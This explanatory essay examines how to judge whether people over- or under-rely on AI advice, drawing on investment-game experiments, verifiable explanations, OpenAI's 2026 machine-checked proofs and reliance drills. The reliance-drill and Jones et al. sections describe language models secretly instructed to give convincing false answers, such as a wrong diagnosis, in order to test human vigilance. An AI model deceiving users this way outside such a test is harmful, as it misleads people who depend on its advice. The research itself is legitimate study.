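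Both kinds of standard are useful. A company deciding how to present an AI system wants to know what users could gain with better information, so it should use everything the analyst knows. That standard is too demanding for criticising a person's decision, because nobody can be expected to act on a record they had no access to. A standard for criticising the decision should include evidence the person had and ignored, and arguably evidence they could easily have obtained. If it included only what they believed, someone who believed an advertisement promising perfect advice could never overrely. How much effort they should have made to obtain more evidence is a separate judgement that the mathematics can't settle.

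The payoffs also have to be the person's own. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers may assume different payoffs from the ones participants have in mind. Suppose that in the investment game, 75 in 100 recipients return half when the adviser says "invest". An analyst who counts average winnings would say that an investor who refuses is underrelying, because the threshold for average winnings is two thirds. But the cautious investor described earlier needs about 82 in 100, so is right to refuse.

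When no record exists, even a standard based on the investor's information needs a starting assumption. Suppose an investor who cares only about average winnings meets a new adviser. The investor knows that either 80 or 55 in 100 recipients return half when the adviser says "invest", but doesn't know which rate is correct. If the two rates seem equally likely, the chance of a return is 67.5%, and investing $10 pays about $10.13 on average. If the higher rate seems only 40% likely, the chance falls to 65% and the average payment to $9.75. The investor should follow the advice under the first assumption and reject it under the second, but has no evidence about this adviser to choose between them.

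## Why the right amount of trust can be unknown, and what can stand in for it

An investor who has just met an adviser can learn how reliable it is by watching it for a while. Suppose the adviser says "invest" for 20 recipients, and 16 of them return half. That result is about 16 times as likely if the true rate is 80% as if it is 55%. An investor who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be 94% confident in the higher one, and an investor who gave it only a 40% chance should be 91% confident. Both should now follow the advice, even though their initial estimates were on opposite sides of the two-thirds threshold.

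Past accuracy on similar questions is the most natural substitute for knowing whether a particular piece of advice is right. But it works only if the investor eventually sees the results and the next recipient resembles the previous 20. These conditions fail in many situations, for largely unrelated reasons.

### Uncertain outcomes and hidden workings

People can't check advice about the future when they act on it. If a financial program predicts that a 35-year-old's savings will last through retirement, she won't know for decades whether the prediction was right.

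However, people can measure an adviser's reliability even when the outcomes it predicts are uncertain. Nobody knows today whether it will rain tomorrow, but a weather forecaster's reliability is easy to measure. If it rained on about 70 of the 100 days on which she gave a 70% chance of rain, people can take her 70% at face value, although the rest stayed dry. Fok and Weld note that some outcomes, such as whether an offender will commit another crime, partly depend on factors that neither the person nor the adviser can observe. This limits how reliable any adviser can be, but people can still measure its reliability.

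The retirement program's results arrive much more slowly than the forecaster's. By the time anyone can score its first predictions, its developers will have replaced it and the economy will have changed.

In other cases, the outcome is available but the adviser's process is opaque. No one can follow step by step how a neural network turns the pixels of a chest X-ray into a probability of pneumonia. A hospital can still compare the network's past predictions with what doctors later found, and may find that its track record is excellent. Being able to read a formula doesn't guarantee that it predicts well.

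Opacity does make it harder to judge how far a record carries over to new cases. Suppose the network has learned to recognise images from the portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients. It may do well at that hospital and badly at another that uses the portable scanner for everybody. A doctor who could trace the network's process would foresee the problem, whereas one who had only the record would discover it from the errors.

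### Questions without an agreed answer

Scoring an adviser requires correct answers, and some questions have none that everyone accepts. Two well-informed judges may disagree about which short story deserves a prize without either being wrong. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos, whose work Fok and Weld draw on, call such tasks judgmental. They contrast judgmental tasks with intellective ones, such as mathematical puzzles, where someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right.

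The adviser's reliability on the short stories is undefined rather than unknown until somebody decides what "correct" means, so watching it judge another thousand stories wouldn't help us measure it. The same is true of many moral questions and much personal advice.

People can sometimes supply a definition of the right answer. If the magazine awards the prize to whichever story its subscribers vote for, the adviser's record is easy to compute. But that record measures how well the adviser predicts votes, which may not matter to an editor who wanted the better story.

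### Records of the wrong thing

The same substitution often happens unnoticed in fields where outcomes seem objective. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, point out that decision-makers usually care about something broader than what an AI system predicts. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial considers the risk to society. The system predicts re-arrest, because courts have data on it. Re-arrest is an imperfect proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that risk because some crimes go undetected and some arrests are unwarranted.

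A poor proxy can make a reasonable decision look like a mistake. Systems that predict re-arrest commonly rate young defendants as high-risk. Judges sometimes override these ratings because they consider young people less culpable. If the defendant is later re-arrested, the usual measure counts the override as a rejection of correct advice. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers might then try to correct this "underreliance" by persuading judges to adopt the system's narrower aim. Agreement can also mislead, since a judge and a system may make the same error about the real risk and still match the recorded outcome.

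This argument can't excuse every override. A judge who misread a defendant can also claim to have considered more than the chance of re-arrest, and re-arrest data alone aren't enough to check that claim. Someone would have to find out what the judge was trying to achieve and whether the decision achieved it.

Even a perfect proxy may be missing for most of the relevant cases. Courts learn whether defendants reoffend only if judges release them, and banks learn whether borrowers default only if they grant the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Similarly, the investor who follows the advice to keep the money doesn't learn what investing it would have returned.

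Suppose a system recommends detaining 200 defendants. Judges detain 150 of them and release the other 50, of whom 10 reoffend. Among the released defendants, the system was right 20% of the time. But the judges may have released the defendants who seemed safest, using information the system didn't have, such as a relative in court who offered to supervise. If none of the 150 detained defendants would have reoffended, the system was right about 10 of the 200, or 5%. If all 150 would have, it was right about 160, or 80%.

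Ten more years of the same records wouldn't narrow that range. To narrow it, the court would have to release some defendants it would otherwise detain, or researchers would have to make assumptions about how judges decide whom to detain. This differs from the retirement program, where results are slow but waiting eventually helps.

Decisions can also change the outcome itself. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a child welfare investigation that connects a family with support and so makes abuse less likely. If a system correctly warned that a child was in danger and a social worker then prevented the harm, the warning will look like a false alarm in the data.

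### Answers that cost too much to check

A question can have a definite answer that someone could establish today, but only with more time or skill than the person receiving the AI's advice has. A mathematician who wants to build on a 50-page proof by an AI system could in principle check every line, but this might take months, and the mathematician might not know the field well enough.

Fok and Weld address this problem by arguing that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation. Their main example is an AI system that determines whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. If the system only answers "yes", people have to solve the maze themselves, trust the answer blindly or ignore it. If it also draws the route, they can trace it and check whether it crosses a wall.

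They compare the route to what computer scientists call a certificate. An example is a colouring of a network of dots joined by lines that uses at most three colours and never gives two joined dots the same colour. Checking a proposed colouring requires only one look at each line, even though finding one can require searching through a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

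A person who has a valid certificate that an answer is correct doesn't need to know how reliable the adviser is. A correct route through a maze is equally good whether it comes from a system that is right 99% of the time or one that is right 10% of the time. When checking the advice is easy enough, it can therefore fully replace the missing standard for how much to trust the adviser.

An explanation often lets a person verify one answer but not the opposite one. A drawn route that crosses a wall shows that the explanation is wrong, but the maze may have another route. And a system that correctly answers "no" has no route to draw. Small changes to the question can also make the answer impossible to verify from the explanation. If the system recommends the nearest of three exits and draws only the route to that one, the person can't tell whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld expect that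 drawing the shortest routes to all three would solve this, though the person would then have to trust that each route is the shortest to its exit.

Most explanations that researchers have tested do not allow this kind of check. For example, a system that classifies film reviews might highlight the phrases that most influenced it. If it wrongly calls a review positive, it may highlight the review's praise for the special effects, and the reader finds the explanation plausible. A system can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead the reader to reject a correct answer.

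Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether people given AI advice with explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did when shown just the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks differed in other ways. Four of the five successes involved answering questions, and the other was the maze.

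### Proofs with and without a machine check

OpenAI's recent mathematical work shows how a certificate can help people who can't check everything themselves. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI also published versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

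Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors. A day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that could be serious.

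The available figures don't show how much a mathematician should trust one of the unchecked manuscripts. Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this includes only the errors that people found in a day. The machine-checked proofs don't provide a usable track record either. A wrong proof can't pass the check, so the proofs that passed are little evidence about the rest. Knowing how often attempts to translate a manuscript into Lean exposed a mistake would be more informative.

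Even a valid machine check may not cover the argument a reader is looking at. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a machine-checkable proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution. But a mathematician who studies the paper because a computer has "verified" it would be relying on a check of a different argument.

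A person therefore still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem and that its assumptions are acceptable. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, which is why the certificate is valuable, but it requires expertise that most readers of the announcement lack.

### Explanations that help without proving anything

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute Fok and Weld's theory. They measure the value of an explanation by how much it improves the expected payoff of a decision, and they start from an ideal Bayesian who sees all the details of the case and the AI's recommendation. If the explanation is computed entirely from those two things, it can't improve this person's decisions:

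best expected payoff with details, recommendation and explanation = best expected payoff with details and recommendation

The ideal decision-maker could work out everything in the explanation without being told. In the maze, it would see the route at once. Real people can't extract all the relevant information from what is in front of them, so explanations help them.

On this view, verifying the answer is only one way to help. An explanation may be more useful if it helps people make better use of what they already know, for example by showing them where the AI is unreliable. In the earlier example, following the adviser on science but not on sport gave 84 right answers, more than the person or the adviser could get alone. A note that the adviser is often wrong about sport would be enough to produce that gain, even though it doesn't verify any answers.

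This refutes, in principle, the claim that only verifiable explanations can help, but the experimental evidence is less clear. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews. Highlighting influential words raised participants' accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Random highlighting can't help people verify the AI's advice, but the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so the highlighting may have persuaded them to follow it more often. Fok and Weld acknowledge that explanations can help in this way. Their claim is about people with AI advice doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone, and the participants did worse than the AI.

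The note about sport is useful only if somebody has already scored the adviser on sport. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's framework likewise requires a definable true state of the world, and data about it, to estimate how much an explanation could help. A route through a maze requires no such data, so someone who lacks a standard can still use it.

### Planting errors

If nobody knows which pieces of real advice are wrong, an organisation can create some that it knows are wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes drills in which investigators secretly introduce mistakes into an AI system's advice and observe whether the user catches them. Companies run a similar test when they send fake scam emails to their own staff to see whether they fall for them.

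Investigators can edit the advice by hand or instruct the AI system to mislead. In one demonstration, Hunter and colleagues gave a language model a medical exam question about a woman with an unusual heart sound. The model usually gave the right diagnosis, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. Under hidden instructions to give a convincing false answer, it diagnosed a narrowed valve instead. When such an error is used as a drill, a medical student passes by reporting it, while accepting it flags the student as possibly overreliant.

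The proposal defines overreliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. Like Schemmer and colleagues' measures, this definition leaves out mistakes that the person would have made anyway. For example, if 50 of 100 students accept the planted diagnosis, but 30 of those 50 would also have got the answer wrong alone, only the other 20 can have overrelied. Hunter and colleagues tell investigators to choose errors that make the advice worse than the user's normal performance, which requires knowing, or at least estimating, how well each user does unaided.

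A failed drill also doesn't show that someone has a bad policy. If an adviser is right 99 times in 100 and checking each answer takes half an hour, a busy doctor may be right to accept most answers without checking, and will then fail many drills. In such cases the definition has the same hindsight problem as the outcome definition, because the doctor could not tell beforehand which problems to solve alone.

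Frequent drills also change the situation they are supposed to measure. If the adviser's natural error rate is 1 in 100 and investigators alter another 5 answers in 100, users face about six times as many errors and have good reason to check more. Hunter and colleagues recognise that users may overcorrect and become underreliant. They recommend discussing the results with users after each drill. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as in the command of nuclear weapons, they recommend running drills only in a training environment.

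Drills can still test reliance in some cases where track records can't. The results of a retirement plan won't be known for decades, but an investigator can put an arithmetic error in it today and see whether the client or the financial adviser notices. A drill requires only that some part of the advice be clearly wrong. It can't test someone's reliance on an AI's judgment of which short story is better, but it could test whether they notice that the AI has confused the plots.

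### Grading a recommendation by its stability

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a substitute for use on questions that have no correct answer, where researchers can't plant a known error in the advice. They test whether a language model keeps making the same recommendation when they change the question in various ways, and use the results to produce a "reliance certificate" for that recommendation. Unlike a route through a maze, which can be checked by following it, the certificate doesn't prove anything about the answer itself.

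The certificate is meant to show the recommendation's epistemic warrant, which Vardi and Sedoc define as the range of circumstances in which it has support. A recommendation has no warrant if nothing supports it for the question as asked. It has conditional warrant if it has support in general but not in every reasonable special case, and basic warrant if it has support in all of those cases too. Strong warrant also requires support for reasonable broader or related questions.

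Suppose someone asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and the model recommends a laptop. It then goes through four tiers of tests:

| Tier | What the testers change | Example | Grade if the model switches to the tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing; they repeat the question | The same question ten more times | No warrant |
| T1 | The presentation, but not the decision | "Tablet or laptop?", or "Which is worse?" | No warrant |
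| T2 | The case becomes more specific | Engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| T3 | The case becomes broader or shifts to a related one | High-school students | Basic warrant |

When the model is asked which is worse, it should answer "tablet" to keep its original preference. A recommendation fails a tier if the model reverses its preference even once, and the first tier it fails determines its grade. A recommendation that passes all four tiers is graded "strong warrant".

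Someone whose question fails at tier T0 or T1 should first ask whether the recommendation has any basis. If it fails at T2, they should find out which special case applies to them. A fine art student, for example, may need different advice from an engineer. A failure at T3 leaves the original recommendation as strong as before, but people shouldn't extend it to, say, high-school students.

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven language models on 100 questions about everyday and professional choices. The models' reported confidence did not match their test results. Two models reported 100% confidence about whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, but changed their answers when asked again or in different words. Another model reported only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its answer passed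 every test.

Vardi and Sedoc state that nobody can directly verify whether the grades track the warrant they are supposed to indicate, because warrant is unobservable. They instead offer indirect evidence that the grades behave as one would expect if they measured warrant. They also leave "support" and "reasonable" undefined, a common practice in philosophy.

One piece of evidence is that people agreed with each other more on questions where the model's recommendation earned a higher grade. The correlation was positive for all seven models, ranging from 0.15 to 0.59, but the weakest was not statistically significant. However, agreement is a doubtful guide to whether a recommendation deserves support. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a popular misconception could both make people agree and make the model's answers stable.

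The other main test used 40 questions for which experts had decided in advance what the grade should be. For five of six models, the grades rose significantly with the experts' categories, but the two matched exactly in only 30% to 60% of cases. More impressively, whenever the experts preferred one option and a model's recommendation earned any grade above "no warrant", the model had chosen the experts' option. This result comes closest to showing that stable recommendations are good ones. But the comparison was possible only because the experts had a preferred answer, so it is weaker evidence about questions on which experts disagree.

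Vardi and Sedoc identify two ways the certificate can go wrong. First, testers can try only a limited number of variations, and missing a relevant one can only make the grade too high. An organisation can reduce this risk by asking people who know the subject to suggest variations. Second, the model can make mistakes, and an inconsistent model may fail to support even a sound recommendation. On the same 100 questions, the number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for a small Llama model. The difference probably comes from the models, so a low grade from a weak model may reflect the model more than the choice.

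Failing the early tests is still informative. If an adviser in the investment game says "invest" when the question mentions investing first and "keep" when it mentions keeping first, the investor has little reason to follow it. Passing is much less informative, because an adviser that says "invest" about every recipient, however the question is worded, would pass all four tiers whether 80 or 55 in 100 recipients return half.

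## Following counterintuitive advice as a sign of overtrust

Schreck and colleagues propose treating people's willingness to follow counterintuitive advice, which contradicts what they would have decided themselves, as a sign that they trust the adviser too much. Unlike track records, certificates and planted errors, this sign doesn't require establishing whether any of the advice is right.

The proposal draws on classic research in social psychology. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people followed an authority's orders against their better judgement. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, some participants abandoned their own judgement under group pressure. Schreck and colleagues suspect that a recommendation from an AI system can have a similar effect.

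### One recommendation in a series of games

Their experiment uses the simplified investment game. They chose an abstract game because earlier experiments had reached conflicting conclusions about whether people favour or avoid algorithms, and the answer seemed to depend on the setting. They hope the results will apply to decisions such as hiring and lending. That is a considerable step, because a loan officer, unlike an investor in the game, has training and a file on the applicant.

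Participants play several rounds for real money. Each round pairs every investor with a new, randomly chosen recipient, so investors can't build relationships and have to judge recipients by how they treated earlier partners. In one predetermined round, the investor also receives a recommendation based on the recipient's past decisions. Some investors learn that it comes from an expert, while others learn that it comes from an AI system, a generative pre-trained transformer (the type of language model behind ChatGPT) instructed to base its recommendations on the recipient's history.

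The published abstract reverses the usual names of the roles. It calls the investor the "trustee" and the recipient the "trustor", whereas most researchers call the person who takes the risk the trustor.

Suppose the new recipient has kept everything in five of the last six rounds. Most investors would keep their money, so advice to invest would be highly counterintuitive. If the recipient had instead returned half in three of the six rounds, neither advice to invest nor advice to keep the money would be very surprising. Schreck and colleagues therefore expect sensible players to reject advice at least when it is most counterintuitive. They do not claim that going against a first impression is always a mistake.

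They measure what players would have done without the advice by asking players what their intuition was and by observing a control group that plays without any advice. Suppose 100 players in the control group see the recipient who kept everything five times out of six, and 10 of them invest. Another 100 players see the same history with the advice to invest, and 45 of them do so. The advice led about 35 of the 100 to invest, but the comparison can't show which of the 45 would have invested anyway. The self-reports can show this if players describe their intuitions accurately.

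Players receive advice only once, so they cannot learn from experience whether the adviser is reliable. This also rules out boredom as a reason for following the advice. Someone who answers dozens of questions with an AI system's help may get bored and start accepting its answers, which an observer could easily mistake for trust.

Schreck and colleagues want the game to resemble real decisions in which nobody can say beforehand whether a person trusts an algorithm too much. No one can reliably predict whether a recipient will return half the money, but everyone finds out afterward. The game therefore reproduces the uncertainty of a loan decision better than that of a moral question, where no later event settles who was right.

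### The argument in three premises

The case for treating this behaviour as a sign of overtrust has three premises:

1. Nothing in the game shows that the adviser predicts recipients better than the player does.
2. Without such evidence, a person should keep a strong judgement of their own.
3. The advice contradicts that judgement.

If all three are true, a player who follows the advice trusts it more than they have reason to.

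This argument doesn't require anyone to know how reliable the adviser is. Unlike the outcome definition, Schreck and colleagues' indicator classifies the decision the same way whether or not the recipient returns half, because the investor had the same reasons for the decision either way. In this respect, the indicator resembles the policy definition when the standard is based on what the investor knows.

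The second premise is a claim about what a reasonable person would do, and the third depends on measuring people's judgements well. The first is about what players know about the adviser, and there is much evidence on what people believe about AI systems before they see one perform.

### What players already believe about AI

The first premise is true in the narrow sense that the experiment gives players only one recommendation and no record of the adviser's past performance. But the argument holds only if players have no evidence from any source about how reliable the adviser is, and most participants in online experiments have encountered AI systems before.

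*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured such beliefs directly in 240 participants, who worked with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants who were generally more inclined to trust automation or who knew more about AI expected higher accuracy before they had seen any results. Participants also carried their expectations from one task to the next. If their estimate of the system's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. These beliefs had more influence on whether participants accepted the system's output than their confidence in their own ability did.

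Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would judge the system afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because a system that does well at one task may have been built by a competent company, which is some reason to expect it to do well at another. This reason is weak when the tasks have little in common. For example, someone whose chatbot has always corrected their spelling well has learned very little about whether it can predict what a stranger will do with $30.

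Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that such expectations can make people give up answers they feel sure of. In one of their experiments, participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then saw a one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant" (LLM stands for large language model) that named an answer as correct but gave no reasons. Participants were on average 87% confident in their answers to the questions used in the early rounds. Yet when the first hint contradicted them, about 30% switched, compared with the 6% or 7% or so expected under the researchers' formula for how often people change an answer by chance.

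Participants followed advice far more often when the adviser could argue for it. In another experiment, they chatted with either a language model or another person, and the instructions called both simply "an advisor". When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of those talking to the model switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those talking to a person. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems tends to start high and then decline. However, the 83% may reflect the model's arguments more than participants' opinions of AI, since its messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisers. Afterwards, 94% of participants who had talked to the model judged that it was an AI system, but they may not have thought so when they changed their answer.

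People also respond to AI advice when they know nothing about how accurate it is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then received an AI assistant's prediction of whether the person was over or under 21, and could revise their estimates. About half were told nothing about the AI's accuracy or how it worked. On average, this group still moved towards the AI's recommendation, and moved furthest when it contradicted an estimate close to 0% or 100%.

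Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no single Bayesian standard for judging these revisions without further assumptions about what a participant believes about the AI. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 10% chance that the person is over 21, and the AI says "over 21". If the participant believes the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups, the estimate should rise to 31%. It should rise to 68% if the participant believes the AI is right 95% of the time, and stay at 10% if the participant believes the AI is no better than a coin toss. A move from 10% to 68% could therefore be correct or far too large, depending on how accurate the participant believed the AI was before the experiment began.

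Researchers could try to remove these beliefs by warning participants that the AI is poor, but warnings may not be enough. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told participants in a letter-recognition task that an AI system would adapt the interface and either improve or worsen their performance, though there was no AI system. Participants had high expectations whichever description they received, and a replication confirmed that the negative description did not lower them. Participants were predicting their own performance rather than deciding whether to take advice, so the result may not carry over fully to the investment game. But it suggests that players will have opinions about an adviser even if they are told nothing about it.

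### Whether those beliefs are justified

Showing that players hold such beliefs does not yet refute the argument, because the beliefs may be unfounded. A player who follows an AI system's advice because "computers don't make mistakes" still trusts it more than they have reason to.

Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had some reason for their high initial trust in the models. They got only about half of the two-option questions right, which is no better than guessing, and the models could answer such questions correctly when not instructed to mislead. Anyone who had used a recent chatbot on a physics problem had reason to expect it to do better than they would. Following the advice was a mistake only because the researchers had told the models to argue for wrong answers.

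Players in the investment game have less reason to defer to the AI. A model's success with physics problems is weak evidence that it can predict a stranger's generosity, and the AI bases its advice only on a history that the investor can also see. It might still interpret that history better. If it had learned from thousands of games, for example, it might know that a recipient's last two decisions matter more than the four before them, whereas an investor who has played only a few rounds would not. But the investor can't tell from the game whether the AI has such experience. Some players may also defer because they assume researchers wouldn't pass on worthless advice.

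The first premise therefore needs to be stronger: the player must have no good reason, from inside or outside the game, to think the adviser predicts better than they do. Researchers can get closer to testing this by asking players, before any advice appears, how many of 100 recipients they expect the adviser to predict correctly. A player who answers 50 expects the adviser to do no better than a coin toss, so if they abandon a strong judgement to follow it, they are acting against their own view of the adviser, however reliable it actually is. A player who answers 90 may be acting consistently by following the advice, and any overtrust lies in that estimate. Researchers can't tell from the game alone whether the estimate was reasonable, so they would have to ask what the player based it on.

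Some of the variations Schreck and colleagues planned would help with this. They intended to change what players learn about the algorithm and how competent and reliable it seems. If players follow a seemingly incompetent adviser as often as a seemingly competent one, their beliefs about its ability can hardly explain their behaviour. The researchers also planned to vary the difficulty of the decision, the amount at stake, and limits on time or budget. They wanted to know whether responses differ with people's dislike of risk, comfort with technology, and readiness to trust others.

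### The findings published in 2024

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024, *Computers in Human Behavior*) describes an interactive experiment with real payments and no particular professional setting. In the experiment, merely knowing that advice came from an AI system caused people to overrely on it. They followed the advice even when it contradicted both the available information about the situation and their own assessment. This often led to worse results for them and also had undesirable effects on others.

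In the investment game, one person's reliance on advice can harm another. Suppose the adviser recommends keeping the $10, and the investor follows the advice although the recipient would have returned half. The investor ends up with $10 instead of $15, and the recipient gets nothing instead of $15. The recipient loses more, despite not having seen the advice or had a say in whether to follow it.

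The 2023 proposal treated following counterintuitive advice as an indicator of overtrust, which could be misleading. In the 2024 article, Klingbeil and colleagues instead explain overreliance as following AI advice even when it contradicts the situation and one's own assessment. If that is the definition, anyone who follows such advice overrelies, however able the adviser is. But then "overrely" loses its usual implication that the person should have acted otherwise. For example, a chess beginner would overrely by playing a strong program's recommended move when it looks like a blunder.

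The reported losses matter because they are evidence of harm that doesn't depend on how overtrust is defined. But frequent losses alone don't show that following the advice was a poor policy, since people who follow a good adviser can "often" lose money and still come out ahead on average. The test is whether people who followed the advice earned less on average than they would have by relying on their own assessment of the same recipients. With a better adviser, the same readiness to follow advice could have left participants better off.

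### What different labels can show

Comparing responses to the same advice when it is labelled as coming from an AI or from an expert avoids some of these difficulties. If researchers assign the labels to players at random, any difference in how often players follow the advice must come from the label or from chance. Researchers do not need to know whether the advice is good, and players' existing beliefs do not bias the comparison, because they are part of the label's effect.

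Another experiment also found that the named source of advice can affect how people respond to it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reports that people's likelihood of using advice depended on whether it was said to come from a human or an AI. Among those who used it, the source made little difference to how they combined it with their own opinion. The pattern was similar for dermatologists deciding whether to take a biopsy. The game would not show this difference between using advice and weighing it, because an investor must keep or hand over the whole stake and so cannot partly follow advice.

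In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice higher for overall quality when it had an expert label than when it had no label. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Labels had much less effect on ratings of expert-written advice. The study measured ratings rather than decisions, but the comparison with unlabelled advice is useful because a gap between AI-labelled and expert-labelled advice could arise either because people are drawn to AI or because they are put off by experts.

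Schreck and colleagues mention earlier research in which changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm reversed the conclusion about which one people preferred to follow. The label "expert" is also odd in the investment game, since few people have heard of a profession that predicts strangers' behaviour in such games. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026) used a simplified student version of the game at Radboud University and found no significant difference between advice labelled as ChatGPT's and advice labelled as human. However, it had only 71 participants instead of the planned minimum of 104, and most were young women studying psychology. The human adviser was presented as a fellow participant rather than an expert, and players saw a summary of each recipient's past moves instead of interacting with them.

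Even a large and repeatable difference between labels would leave open which group relies on the advice appropriately. Suppose that 60 of 100 investors follow the advice to invest $10 when they think it comes from an AI system, and 40 of 100 do so when they think it comes from an expert. Everyone else keeps their money. What each group earns on average depends on how many of the recipients would return half:

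| Recipients who would return half | Average with AI label | Average with expert label | Best policy for average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 in 100 | $10.75 | $10.50 | Always follow the advice |
| 50 in 100 | $8.50 | $9.00 | Never follow the advice |

Both groups follow the advice too rarely in the first row and too often in the second. The AI label adds 20 followers per 100 in both rows, so comparing the labels alone doesn't show that it reduces underreliance in the first row and increases overreliance in the second.

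Players may reasonably respond to the label even though it doesn't affect how good the advice is, because, unlike the researchers, they don't know that the advice is the same under both labels. To them, the label is information about where the advice came from. Someone with good reason to think that AI systems predict people better than experts do should give the advice more weight under the AI label. Whether players have such a reason is again a question about their outside beliefs.

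A difference in how much people follow advice also doesn't prove a difference in how much they trust it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, a question without a correct answer. They first discussed it with either a chatbot or another person, and the researchers told them truthfully which it was. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot and £28.30 after talking to a person, a difference small enough to be chance.

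Part of the explanation may be that when the two kinds of adviser named an amount, they recommended almost the same one on average (£36.70 and £35.90), so trusting the chatbot more gave participants little reason to act differently. Counterintuitive advice does give people who trust the adviser more a reason to act differently, which is an advantage of Schreck and colleagues' design. But some players may follow that advice out of deference to authority, reluctance to stand alone, or other motives that Milgram and Asch studied. They would be relying on the AI system without necessarily believing that it was right.

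## When following counterintuitive advice is reasonable

When people have no evidence that an adviser predicts better than they do, whether they should follow its counterintuitive advice depends on how good they can expect it to be, what they already believe and how bad a mistake would be. An investor with a strong judgement of their own should certainly keep it if they expect the adviser to do no better than a coin toss. But many people think an unfamiliar adviser might be good, and treating their switch to its advice as overtrust assumes that they should have kept their own strong judgement anyway.

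### How reliable the adviser has to be

Let *q* be the adviser's reliability, and assume it is the same for both answers. The adviser says "invest" with probability *q* about a recipient who would return half, and with probability 1 − *q* about one who would keep everything. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of a return after "invest" = odds before the advice × *q*/(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.8, for example, "invest" makes the odds of a return four times as high. "Keep" divides them by the same number.

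Suppose the recipient's history suggests a 30% chance of a return, or odds of 3 to 7. A risk-neutral investor would invest only if the chance were above two thirds, or odds of 2 to 1, so the advice has to multiply the odds by more than 14/3. That requires *q* to exceed 14/17, or about 0.82.

An adviser that is right 80% of the time therefore isn't good enough. Of 100 such recipients, 30 would return half, and the adviser recommends investing with about 24 of them. It also recommends investing with about 14 of the other 70. Only 24 of its 38 recommendations to invest are right, or 63%, and following them returns an average of $9.47 for every $10 invested. The adviser with a record of 80 in 100 earlier in the investment game was better, because that record counted only recipients for whom it had said "invest".

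Now suppose the investor sees an 80% chance of a return and the adviser says "keep". The odds of a return are 4 to 1 and only have to fall below 2 to 1 for keeping the money to be the better choice, so the investor should follow the advice if *q* exceeds two thirds.

| Chance of a return before the advice | Advice | Reliability needed to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Keep | 0.67 |
| 50% | Invest | 0.67 |
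| 30% | Invest | 0.82 |
| 10% | Invest | 0.95 |
| 1% | Invest | 0.995 |

How easily advice should change a person's decision depends on how far their judgement is from the point where the decision would change, and the payoffs determine that point. If that point is just below an 80% chance of a return, an investor who is 80% sure of a return should change their decision more readily than one who is 70% sure of losing the money, even though the first investor is more confident.

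### When the adviser's reliability is unknown

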